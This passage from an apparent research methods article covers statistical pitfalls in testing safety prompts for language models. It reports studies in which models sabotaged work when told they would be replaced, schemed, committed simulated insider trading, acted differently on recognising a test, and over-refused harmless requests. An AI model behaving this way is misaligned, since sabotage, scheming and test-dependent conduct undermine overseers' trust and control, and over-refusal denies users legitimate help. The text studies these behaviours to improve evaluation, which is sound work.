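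Larger changes to the text did not reliably have larger effects, and more capable models' scores were not reliably more stable. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt shifted almost every model's scores more than repeating the same prompt did. The other two tests showed this less clearly. One change, presenting the request as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy, mostly in the less capable models, but it arguably alters the meaning and so is a poor example of mere rewording.

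Four runs are too few to judge a single rewording. If a model gives the bad answer half the time whatever the wording, the difference between a rate from four runs and a rate from 20 has a standard error of

√(0.25/4 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.27

or 27 points. Ignoring its sign, the difference would average about 22 points by chance alone. A fair noise baseline therefore has to use the same numbers of runs as the comparison that it is supposed to calibrate.

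With enough runs, a safety prompt can be tested against 19 rewordings of the control prompt, each run as often as the safety prompt. If the safety prompt were no different from one more rewording, it would have a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of having the lowest unsafe rate. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the rewordings must change the text about as much as the safety prompt does. If they differed only by a comma, almost any real addition would stand out.

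### Removing one sentence at a time

If a prompt has several sentences, removing them one by one can show which of them matter. Google DeepMind did this with harmful text instead of safety text. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) placed Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage their work, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The cause of any one failure is hard to find because another model improvises much of each simulation, so two runs can differ in many ways. The team therefore built an "investigator" agent, which the company describes in its post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. The agent first rebuilds a failed run as a fixed environment and adjusts it until the misbehaviour recurs reliably. It then forms hypotheses about the cause, changes one part of the environment at a time and reruns the model.

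In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. Removing the replacement threat, a sentence about "wiping model weights", cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. The post reports that removing language that called the model "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced the rate further, though 0.2% was already close to zero.

The drop after the first removal is probably not due to chance. An observed rate of 0.2% implies at least about 400 runs, and with that many in each condition, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The size of the drop is less certain, because the investigator had tuned the environment to make sabotage frequent and then searched for changes that reduced it. Both steps make a large difference more likely, so the best estimate would come from new runs with the sentence chosen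 in advance.

Removing one sentence at a time can also miss the effect of sentences that overlap. If a safety prompt contains both "Do not delete files" and "Leave every file in place", removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would. The effects of single removals therefore need not add up to the effect of the whole prompt. Testing every combination of *k* sentences takes 2ᵏ versions, which is only eight for the three-sentence safety suffix in the GAP study but 1,024 for a ten-sentence prompt. For longer prompts, a team can remove whole paragraphs, or test each sentence both by adding it alone to the control and by removing it from the full prompt. Replacing the removed sentence with neutral text keeps the length constant.

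### Familiar test scenarios

The wording of the scenario matters as well as the wording of the prompt. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, from Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI makes decisions, uses "safety prompts" to mean test scenarios, not safety instructions. It examined a well-known scenario, published in November 2023, that tempts a model to commit insider trading. Aithos wrote 200 versions with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Aithos ran each version 100 times on every model.

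Claude Sonnet 4 did not commit insider trading in any version. Llama 2 did so more often as the text got longer, and its rate on the original did not stand out. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs on the original and at similar rates on versions of similar length, but almost never on much shorter versions and rarely on much longer ones. Llama 3.3 did so in more than 85% of runs on the original and about 1% on much shorter versions. Its rates on the other versions were high but erratic.

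Aithos suspects that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 saw the published scenario in training and learned a bad response to that text. This is possible, but several older models also did worst near the original, including some whose training data ended before it was published. A simpler explanation is that people publish a scenario because it produces striking behaviour, so other versions would tend to produce less of it even if no model had seen the original. The much shorter versions may also have put less pressure on the models to commit the crime.

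Either explanation is a problem for an experiment that relies on one famous scenario. A safety prompt could improve Llama 3.3 by up to 85 points on the original text, but by at most one point on a short version. A model can also recognise from familiar wording that the scenario is a test. In preliminary work described in *Rephrasing reduces eval awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally failed to recognise questions from a mathematics test set as test questions after the researcher had rewritten them. Rewording each scenario and including some unpublished ones guards against both problems.

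### When the prompt gives away the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A safety prompt can trigger it. For example, "Never open patient records without permission" is an instruction, but it also hints that someone is checking whether the model will open them. The experiment then confounds the instruction with the hint. If the model behaves more safely because of the hint, the effect may shrink in real use, where nothing else about the situation suggests a test.

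System prompts can affect whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated this awareness even in capable models. Many safety prompts include similar instructions, such as asking the model to consider the risks of its own actions.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of explicit hints on 35 open-weight models given harmful requests. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered the average compliance rate from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Since these opposite statements had nearly the same effect, the cause may be a general sense that the response matters, not a belief about being in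 a test. To estimate noise, the team ran identical prompts twice and found differences of at most 0.8 points. But those prompts were harmless requests, and Larsen found that responses to borderline harmful ones vary more.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed on how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the more artificial scenarios may also have been easier to refuse. In one episode the model reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured a substance it suspected it should refuse to handle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that add or remove thoughts about being tested directly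 in the model's reasoning. These edits changed the rate of covert actions in one experiment, but had small effects at most on open-weight reasoning models in another. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives the direction of the change, reporting that covert harmful behaviour increased when the awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

The direction also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models comply with harmful requests more often when they suspect a capability test, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini schemed more when it assumed the test measured its ability to scheme. A safety prompt that reveals a test could therefore make one model look safer and another look more dangerous, which would appear in the data as heterogeneity.

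Researchers use realism checks to reduce the problem or at least measure it. According to the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's new test environment imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models in it consider the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard version of Petri, an open-source testing tool. Anthropic, which makes Petri, has since made the tool's simulated conversations more realistic too. Researchers usually check realism by counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, but this misses awareness that the model never puts into words. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it.

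Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that models can behave differently during tests even when their reasoning never mentions testing. They trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests, then removed every mention of testing from the reasoning. The difference in style remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. A stricter check is to show a model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Igor Ivanov, who builds such tests, found that Petri's measures work well against spoken suspicion but still fail this check. The Google DeepMind team regards the strictest form, in which the model must pick the test out of a pair, as an upper limit, because the question gives the model a strong clue.

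A safety-prompt experiment should run these checks separately for the treatment and the control, because a difference between the two would bias the estimated effect. It can also test every scenario in a realistic version and an obviously artificial one. If the safety prompt lowers the unsafe rate by 20 points in the artificial version and 5 in the realistic one, most of the benefit depends on the scenario being artificial. Another useful control is a prompt that mentions a grader but gives no safety instruction. Without such checks, a low rate of unsafe behaviour in current models is not reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise advises readers to interpret an absence of failures in its alignment tests alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

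### Choosing the wordings in advance

The GAP study used one wording per suffix, so its results apply to those particular sentences. To support a claim about an instruction, such as "check for authorisation before acting", a study needs to test several wordings of it. Google DeepMind tried ten versions of a prompt that encouraged Gemini to act independently, and models without a hidden goal schemed under only two. Testing just one version, chosen at random, would have had an 80% chance of showing no scheming. Even neutral paraphrases can matter. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a model was under oversight, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in some others.

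The rule is to fix the wordings before seeing any results:

1. Write down what the instruction must convey, and what it must not add.
2. Collect many candidate wordings from several writers or models, so that they don't all share one style.
3. Have someone who has seen no results reject the candidates that change the meaning.
4. Draw the wordings for the experiment at random from those that remain, and do the same for the control.
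5. Run all of them and report every result.

The estimate is then the average effect over the wordings. If the true effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of ω, drawing *W* of them adds ω²/*W* to the variance of that average. It is impossible to estimate ω from one wording, even with more samples or scenarios. The best *W* depends on the cost of the other parts of the experiment.

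Choosing the wording after seeing the results biases the estimate even if all wordings work equally well. With ten equally good wordings and a standard error of 4 points for each, the best will look about 6 points better than the average by chance. A developer who plans to use only one wording may still want to pick the best performer, but should then measure its effect again on new scenarios and limit the claim to that wording.

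## Which outcome should be measured, and on what scale?

Two models can respond equally to a safety prompt on one scale and very differently on another. The treatment effect has so far been a difference in percentage points, but researchers also use relative risks and log-odds differences. If a model's rate of unsafe responses is *p*₀ under the control prompt and *p*₁ under the safety prompt, then

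percentage-point difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

relative risk = *p*₁ / *p*₀

log-odds difference = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

The odds are the number of unsafe responses for each safe one, so an unsafe-response rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 10% means odds of 1/9. A log-odds difference of −1 multiplies the odds by about 0.37, and its effect on the rate depends on the starting rate.

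| Control rate | Rate after a log-odds shift of −1 | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.8% | −13.2 points | 0.85 |
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 points | 0.54 |
| 10% | 3.9% | −6.1 points | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.37% | −0.63 points | 0.37 |

If each row were a different model, a team comparing percentage-point changes would conclude that the prompt works 37 times as well in the second model as in the fourth. On the log-odds scale, the prompt has the same effect in every model, and only the starting rates differ.

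Real data usually fall somewhere in between. For the role prompt that Wang and colleagues tested on five models, the largest effect in points was 4.3 times the smallest. The log-odds differences calculated from the same average rates range from −1.2 to −3.3, a ratio of 2.7. The ranking also changes, with Qwen3-8B-Think showing the largest effect in points and Qwen3-8B the largest in log-odds. Starting rates therefore seem to account for some, but not all, of the variation between these models.

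### Choosing a scale

A developer needs the percentage-point difference to work out how many unsafe responses a prompt will prevent. In a service that receives a million risky requests a day, a prompt that lowers the unsafe-response rate from 50% to 26.9% prevents 231,000 unsafe responses a day, while one that lowers it from 1% to 0.37% prevents 6,300.

Relative risk helps when the test requests are much harder than those in real use. If the prompt removes 60% of unsafe responses at every level of difficulty, the developer can apply that figure to the service's own rate of unsafe responses. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients differ in baseline risk. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT guideline for clinical trials, explains that relative effects are generally more stable across levels of baseline risk but can overstate the benefit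 when the outcome is rare. Relative risk also depends on whether the team counts unsafe or safe responses. If the unsafe rate falls from 1% to 0.37%, the number of unsafe responses falls by 63%, but the number of safe ones rises by only 0.6%.

Log-odds suit statistical models that cover many AI models, because no shift in log-odds can push a rate below 0% or above 100%. The size of the shift is also the same whether the team counts safe or unsafe responses. However, log-odds are hard to interpret, and readers often mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of rates. In the 50% row of the table, the odds fall by 63% but the rate falls by only 46%.

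Log-odds effects should also come from comparisons within scenarios. Suppose the control rate is 90% in one scenario and 10% in another, and the prompt shifts the log-odds by −1 in both. The average rate falls from 50% to 40%, a log-odds shift of only −0.39. A model whose rates vary widely across scenarios would therefore seem less responsive than a model with similar rates throughout, even if the prompt shifted both models' log-odds by the same amount in every scenario. The figures for Wang and colleagues have this weakness because they come from averages.

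Safety-prompt experiments need to report effects both on an absolute scale, in percentage points, and in log-odds. If a prompt's effect differs between models in percentage points but is the same in log-odds, the models' different starting rates are enough to explain the difference. If the effect differs on both scales, the models probably respond differently to the prompt. CONSORT likewise recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects, though *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests a simpler alternative: reporting the rate in each group and one measure of the effect, so that readers can calculate the others.

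### Models that start at zero

No scale can show an improvement in a model that never fails under the control prompt. On the log-odds scale, a failure rate of zero is minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a response to both the safe and unsafe counts, but then 0 unsafe responses out of 100 give log-odds of −5.3 and 0 out of 1,000 give −7.6. The estimated effect would therefore depend on the number of runs.

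Models that tie at zero unsafe choices may still be very different, as *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found with 17 models and 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the model read that it had already taken three harmful actions, such as paying for a leaked exam, and then chose from two safe and two unsafe next steps. One system prompt only asked for a choice, while the other added a sentence telling the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. Six models made no unsafe choices under the first prompt.

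| Model | Unsafe, neutral prompt | Unsafe, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |

A safety prompt tested only under the neutral prompt would have shown no benefit in any of the six models. Under the second prompt, it could have lowered Sonnet's rate by up to 98 points and Haiku's by up to 14. The sentence produced these higher rates only in combination with the harmful history. When all three earlier actions were safe, no model's rate exceeded 8%.

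The individual percentages are less certain than they look. Each model faced each scenario once per prompt, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A later part of the experiment apparently repeated the condition with the harmful history and the added sentence. In that repeat, Opus 4.7 scored about 70% instead of 91%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 5% instead of 22%. Still, differences of about 20 points are far too small to explain the gap between Sonnet and Haiku.

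Many public test sets now leave little room for improvement. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models refused 60% to 98% of the requests in sets of harmful prompts, and almost none of the harmless ones in older sets such as XSTest. Some refusals also come from the provider's filter rather than the model. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A safety prompt may have no influence on such a filter, so an experiment should count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals.

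A team can avoid floors and ceilings by running a pilot and keeping the scenarios with intermediate rates of unsafe responses in the control runs. It must then collect new control runs for the main experiment. If it kept only scenarios with at least one unsafe control response and reused those runs as the control, even a useless prompt would seem to help, because some scenarios would have been kept only because their pilot runs happened to be unsafe more often than usual. The result also applies only to borderline scenarios, where a prompt has the most room to change behaviour.

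### More refusal or better judgment?

A prompt that made a model refuse every request would eliminate unsafe responses but make the model useless. To detect this, the experiment needs to include both safe and unsafe requests and measure two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of safe requests that it refuses.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of judgment and a measure of caution. It treats each request as having some degree of apparent danger. Unsafe requests appear more dangerous on average, but the two groups overlap, and the model refuses whatever lies above a threshold. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the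 position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains in applying the theory to when language models should act. The formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

where *z* converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(90%) = 1.28. A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

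Here are two invented safety prompts given to the same model.

| Condition | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Prompt A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Prompt B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

For Prompt A, *z*(90%) = 1.282 and *z*(30%) = −0.524, which gives *d′* = 1.282 + 0.524 ≈ 1.81, the same as without a prompt. Prompt A has only moved the threshold, while Prompt B has improved the model's judgment. The two prompts would score the same on a test that used only harmful requests.

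The choice between prompts also depends on how common unsafe requests are. If they make up 1 in 1,000, then for every 100,000 requests Prompt A stops 20 unsafe responses and refuses about 20,000 more safe requests. In a test set that is half unsafe, those two counts would be about equal, so a developer should weight the two rates by an estimate of how common unsafe requests are in real traffic.

These formulas assume that both groups of requests have the same standard deviation. Suppose the safe group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the unsafe group has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 then changes the calculated *d′* from 1.67 to 1.33, although the model is no worse at telling the groups apart. A small change in *d′* that accompanies a large change in *c* therefore may not reflect a change in that ability.

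### Evidence on refusal and judgment

Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated *d′* and *c* for every combination of their 13 models, eight prompt families and three levels of clarity. The clarity levels ran from vague prompts, through explicit ones, to explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases. To compare the influence of each factor, they used

partial η² = SS(factor) / [SS(factor) + SS(error)]

where SS, the sum of squares, measures the variation that a factor accounts for or that remains unexplained. A value of 0 means the factor explains nothing, and a value of 1 means it explains everything that the other factors leave over.

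| Factor | Partial η² for *d′* | Partial η² for *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that system prompts mainly change how willing a model is to refuse. Their results for prompt clarity support this well. Average *c* fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with the most specific, while *d′* rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that chance could explain.

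The contrast between *c* and *d′* for prompt family is weaker than the table suggests. Because of the ½ in its formula, *c* has half the standard error of *d′* when the errors in the two rates are independent, so a shift of the same size accounts for more of the variation in *c*. In raw units, average *c* differed by 0.25 between the "Refuse" and "Answer" families, and average *d′* differed by 0.21 between the "Answer" and "Evidence" families. The stronger argument for the contrast is that *c* changed in the same direction in all 13 models, while *d′* did not.

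The three commercial models add little to these results because they received few requests. The 28 requests that all the models shared include only eight unsafe ones, which gives 24 responses per model when the three wordings of a prompt are combined. Refusing 23 of these instead of all 24 would lower a model's estimated *d′* by 0.5, more than twice the gap between the "Answer" and "Evidence" families. The ten open-weight models alone show the same pattern, with values for prompt family of 0.063 for *d′* and 0.360 for *c*.

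The analysis also treated models and prompts as fixed effects rather than as samples from a wider population. Its significance tests therefore do not show whether the results would hold for models other than these thirteen or for new kinds of safety prompt.

A different kind of prompt may well improve judgment. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, hid them in texts of up to 64,000 tokens and asked models to describe the complete procedure. No fragment revealed the whole request, so a model had to combine them to recognise the harm. The safety prompt was an instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. The researchers also gave the models 100 harmless but sensitive requests at each of three text lengths.

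| Model | Safe on harmful requests, without → with prompt | Refusals of harmless requests, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

The prompt made all three models much safer, but its effect on refusals of harmless requests varied. GPT-5.2 refused almost six times as many as before. GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer, but the difference was about five responses out of 300 and could be due to chance.

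If safe responses are treated as refusals, a rough *d′* rises by 0.7 to 1.8 in the three models, and the criterion falls in all three. A plausible reason is that this prompt pointed the models to something they had overlooked, whereas telling a model to put safety first mostly amounts to telling it to be more careful. The calculation is only a guide because Fu and colleagues scored responses to the two kinds of request differently. A response to a harmful request counted as safe unless it received the worst of five scores, so a vague or incomplete answer could pass. For harmless requests, only a complete refusal counted as a refusal.

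### When the judge's errors depend on the prompt

All of these rates rely on a judge, whose mistakes carry over into the estimated effect. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of truly safe ones that it labels safe. If the true unsafe rate is θ, the judge reports a rate of

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

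If the judge is equally accurate under both prompts, subtracting one rate from the other gives

judged difference = (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) × true difference

If a judge correctly labels 90% of unsafe responses and 90% of safe ones, the measured difference in percentage points is 80% of the true difference. Relative risk is distorted far more when unsafe responses are rare, because most responses labelled unsafe are then false alarms. For example, a true fall in the unsafe response rate from 1% to 0.37% is measured as a fall from 10.8% to 10.3%, so the relative risk appears to be 0.95 instead of 0.37.

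It is more dangerous for the judge's accuracy to differ with and without the safety prompt, because this can reverse the sign of the estimated effect (Schultzberg 2026, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*). Suppose a safety prompt raises the true unsafe rate from 40% to 42%, but also leads the model to add apologies and warnings to its unsafe responses. If these additions lower the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 80% while specificity stays at 95%, the judged unsafe rate falls from 39% to 36.5%. The slightly harmful prompt then appears helpful, and testing more scenarios would make the estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

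Style influences some judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) explains that models often apologise when they refuse, which makes an apology a natural but unreliable sign of a safe response. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites that work as showing that apologetic language could flip judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting responses as stories increased one judge's miss rate for unsafe responses by 24 percentage points but barely changed human judgments.

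More recent results are less alarming for most judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added text before or after 600 responses without changing the responses themselves. Additions that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of two judges' correct verdicts and at most 0.6% of the correct verdicts of the other language-model judges. Additions that also made a new claim had larger effects on the two vulnerable judges. For example, an opening refusal flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, although instructions to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content cut this to 1.7%. With a vulnerable judge, a change of tone alone could therefore produce a false treatment effect of about 2 percentage points, and a safety prompt that made a model refuse and then answer anyway could produce one of nearly 20 points.

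Programs that detect refusals by searching for set phrases are especially prone to miscounting them. In the *Door-in-the-Face* experiment, such a program counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses as refusals, while a proper judge counted 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. A safety prompt could change that opening, and therefore the measured refusal rate, without changing the rest of the response. For agents, researchers can avoid this problem by logging forbidden tool calls.

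### Estimating the judge's bias

*Skewed Score*, a framework by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates the bias of a judge together with the effect under study. The researchers have both people and the automated judge score responses, then fit one statistical model to all the scores. One of their examples asks whether a judge favours answers from its own model family. The same method works for a safety prompt, with

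log-odds of an "unsafe" label = β₀ + β₁*J* + β₂*S* + β₃*JS*

Here *J* is 1 for the automated judge and 0 for a person, and *S* is 1 for the safety prompt and 0 for the control. β₁ is the judge's general strictness compared with people, which does not bias the log-odds effect. β₂ is the prompt's effect when people do the rating, and β₃ is the amount added to that effect when the judge does the rating. In the invented example above, β₂ is +0.08 and β₃ is −0.19, so the effect measured with the judge is −0.11.

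The framework can also include the length of the response, with a separate slope for each grader, to test whether the judge rewards longer or shorter responses. In a safety-prompt experiment, however, a response may be shorter because the model left out the dangerous steps, and adjusting the treatment effect for length would then remove part of a real improvement. Dubois and colleagues use simulated data in all their examples, so the examples show how to run the analysis but not how large such biases are in practice.

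Blinding the judge to the system prompt prevents it from giving a response credit for the safety instruction itself. The response's style can still bias the judge, and a response may reveal its condition by mentioning the instruction. Hiding the user's request as well causes errors. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge was given only the response, and it was sometimes impossible to tell whether a factual explanation was a direct answer or a safe alternative to something harmful.

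Their check of the judge against a human rater shows why overall agreement is not enough. The two agreed on 72 of 105 responses, including 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals. But of the 27 that the rater called safe help (limited assistance or a harmless alternative), the judge gave only 5 the same label and called 15 compliance. A prompt that replaced flat refusals with safe help could therefore appear to make a model more compliant. A single rater's labels can also be wrong, and a later review found that both the judge and the rater had applied the definitions inconsistently.

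With human labels for a random sample of responses from each condition, a team can correct the estimate:

corrected effect = judged effect − (judge's error with safety prompt − judge's error with control)

Each error is the judge's unsafe rate minus the human raters' rate in the labelled sample. In the invented example, the errors are −5.5 and −1 points, so the corrected effect is −2.5 + 4.5 = +2 points, which is the true value. The sample must be random, rather than only the responses that look difficult, because *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that corrections of this kind fail on non-random samples.

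Another method, described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), estimates sensitivity and specificity from human labels and solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The team should estimate these accuracies separately for the two prompts, and ideally for each model, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that a correction may not work equally well for every model.

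Estimating the correction takes many human labels. If the judge and the human disagree on 10% of responses, and the team labels *m* responses per condition, the standard error of the correction is at most about √(2 × 0.10/*m*). That is 4.5 points for 100 labels per condition and 1.4 points for 1,000, not counting variation from the choice of judge. With 100 labels per condition, the team can therefore detect a severe bias but would probably miss the 4.5-point bias in the example.

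## To which models does an estimated effect apply?

Teams that test a safety prompt on several models usually report one average effect. Readers can take that number as an estimate of three different quantities, or estimands:

- the average effect over the models on the panel
- the average effect over a wider population of models, of which the panel is a sample
- the effect in the next model that someone uses with the prompt

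A company that serves exactly the models on the panel needs to know the panel average. A researcher who writes that a prompt "makes language models safer" is making a claim about the population average. A developer about to switch to a newly released model needs to know the effect on that model. The best estimate may be the same in all three cases, but the margins of error can differ tenfold.

### Three intervals from eight models

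Suppose a safety prompt changes the rate of unsafe responses in eight models by −30, −22, −15, −8, −4, −1, +2 and +6 percentage points. Each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, and the errors are independent. The mean effect is −9 points.

The only uncertainty in the average over these eight models is the chance error in each estimate. The variance of one estimate is 4² = 16, the variance of the average of eight is 16/8 = 2, and the standard error is √2 = 1.41. The 95% interval is −9 ± 1.96 × 1.41, or −11.8 to −6.2.

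For the population average, the choice of models adds uncertainty, because another eight models would have had other effects. The spread of the results shows how much this matters. The differences from the mean are −21, −13, −6, 1, 5, 8, 11 and 15. Their squares add up to 1,082, and dividing by 7 (one less than the number of models) gives an observed variance of 154.6. Part of that is chance error, so

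τ² = observed variance − noise variance = 154.6 − 16 = 138.6

and τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is about 11.8 points. The mean of eight models differs from the population average both because of τ and because of noise, so its variance is (138.6 + 16)/8 = 19.3 and its standard error is 4.40. Eight models give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval therefore uses the *t* distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution and replaces 1.96 with 2.365. The result is −9 ± 10.4, or −19.4 to +1.4.

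A new model's effect differs from the population average by a typical amount τ, and the population average is also uncertain. The two variances add to 138.6 + 19.3 = 157.9, whose square root is 12.57. Multiplying this by 2.365 gives 29.7, so the prediction interval is −9 ± 29.7, or −38.7 to +20.7.

| Estimand | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over these eight models | 1.41 | 1.96 | −11.8 to −6.2 |
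| Average over the population | 4.40 | 2.365 | −19.4 to +1.4 |
| Effect in a new model | 12.57 | 2.365 | −38.7 to +20.7 |

The prompt clearly made these eight models safer on average. Whether it makes models in general safer is uncertain, and under the same assumptions it has about a 25% chance of making the next model less safe. A developer who uses one of the eight needs that model's own estimate rather than these intervals, and data from the other models can improve that estimate.

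Collecting more responses from the same eight models would barely narrow the population interval. Without any chance error in the responses, the interval for the eight models would shrink to a point, but the population interval would still run from −18.8 to +0.8. Testing 32 models with the same spread would narrow the population interval to between −13.5 and −4.5. The prediction interval would narrow only to between −33.4 and +15.4, and even with unlimited models it would still run from about −32 to +14, because the true effects differ that much between models.

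### What the calculation assumes

The prediction interval assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, and eight models are too few to check this. The assumption looks doubtful here because three models improved a lot and the other five changed little. The population may consist of some models that respond to the prompt and others that don't. The interval extends to +20.7, although no tested model exceeded +6.

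A cruder method avoids the assumption. If the next model's estimated effect is equally likely to hold any rank among the nine, it has a 7 in 9 chance (78%) of falling between the lowest and highest so far, −30 and +6. This method needs 39 models to give a 95% interval, since 38/40 = 0.95.

The errors may not be independent either, because experiments usually test the models on the same scenarios, and an unlucky draw of scenarios can shift all the estimated effects together. If 6 of the 16 units of noise variance were shared this way, the standard error of the panel average would be √(6 + 10/8) = 2.7 points instead of 1.4 for conclusions that extend beyond those scenarios.

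### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have long known that it is a mistake to treat a result about a particular sample as if it applied to everything similar. Herbert Clark named one version of this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment that Clark used. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher draws a few nouns and verbs at random, and the nouns happen to be easier. With enough participants, the difference is statistically significant, and she concludes that people spell nouns better. A second researcher draws different words and reaches the opposite conclusion just as firmly. Adding participants makes the result for the chosen words more precise but provides no information about other words.

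Both researchers treated the words as a fixed effect, as if any other words would have given the same result. They should have treated the words as a random effect, a sample whose members differ. In a safety-prompt experiment, the models correspond to the words and the responses to the participants.

If the population average in the eight-model example were really zero, a team that tested it using the panel's standard error of 1.41 would find a "significant" effect about 53% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because the standard error for estimating the population average is actually 4.40. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports similar inflation in simulated language experiments, where false positives were at least ten times as frequent as intended in extreme cases.

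Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same problem in experiments that use, for example, photographs of a few Black and white people to measure racial attitudes. They complained that researchers had largely ignored decades of warnings, partly because older methods of analysis could not easily handle two random factors at once. Their solution is a mixed model that treats both the participants and the photographs as samples. The method also suits experiments that test every AI model on every scenario.

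Ball and colleagues applied the idea to language models by asking GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list. With lists of 20 items drawn from "mango" and "peach", it was right 48.2% of the time. Putting the list before the question raised that to 76.2%, and changing the words to "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. Each figure comes from 500 runs and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so reporting the first figure as GPT-4's ability to count would have been precise but misleading. GPT-4 is now old, but the statistical point does not depend on how well it counts. The experiment varied wordings and list contents within one model. A team that tests only one wording on one model risks wrongly generalizing both to other wordings and to other models.

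### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

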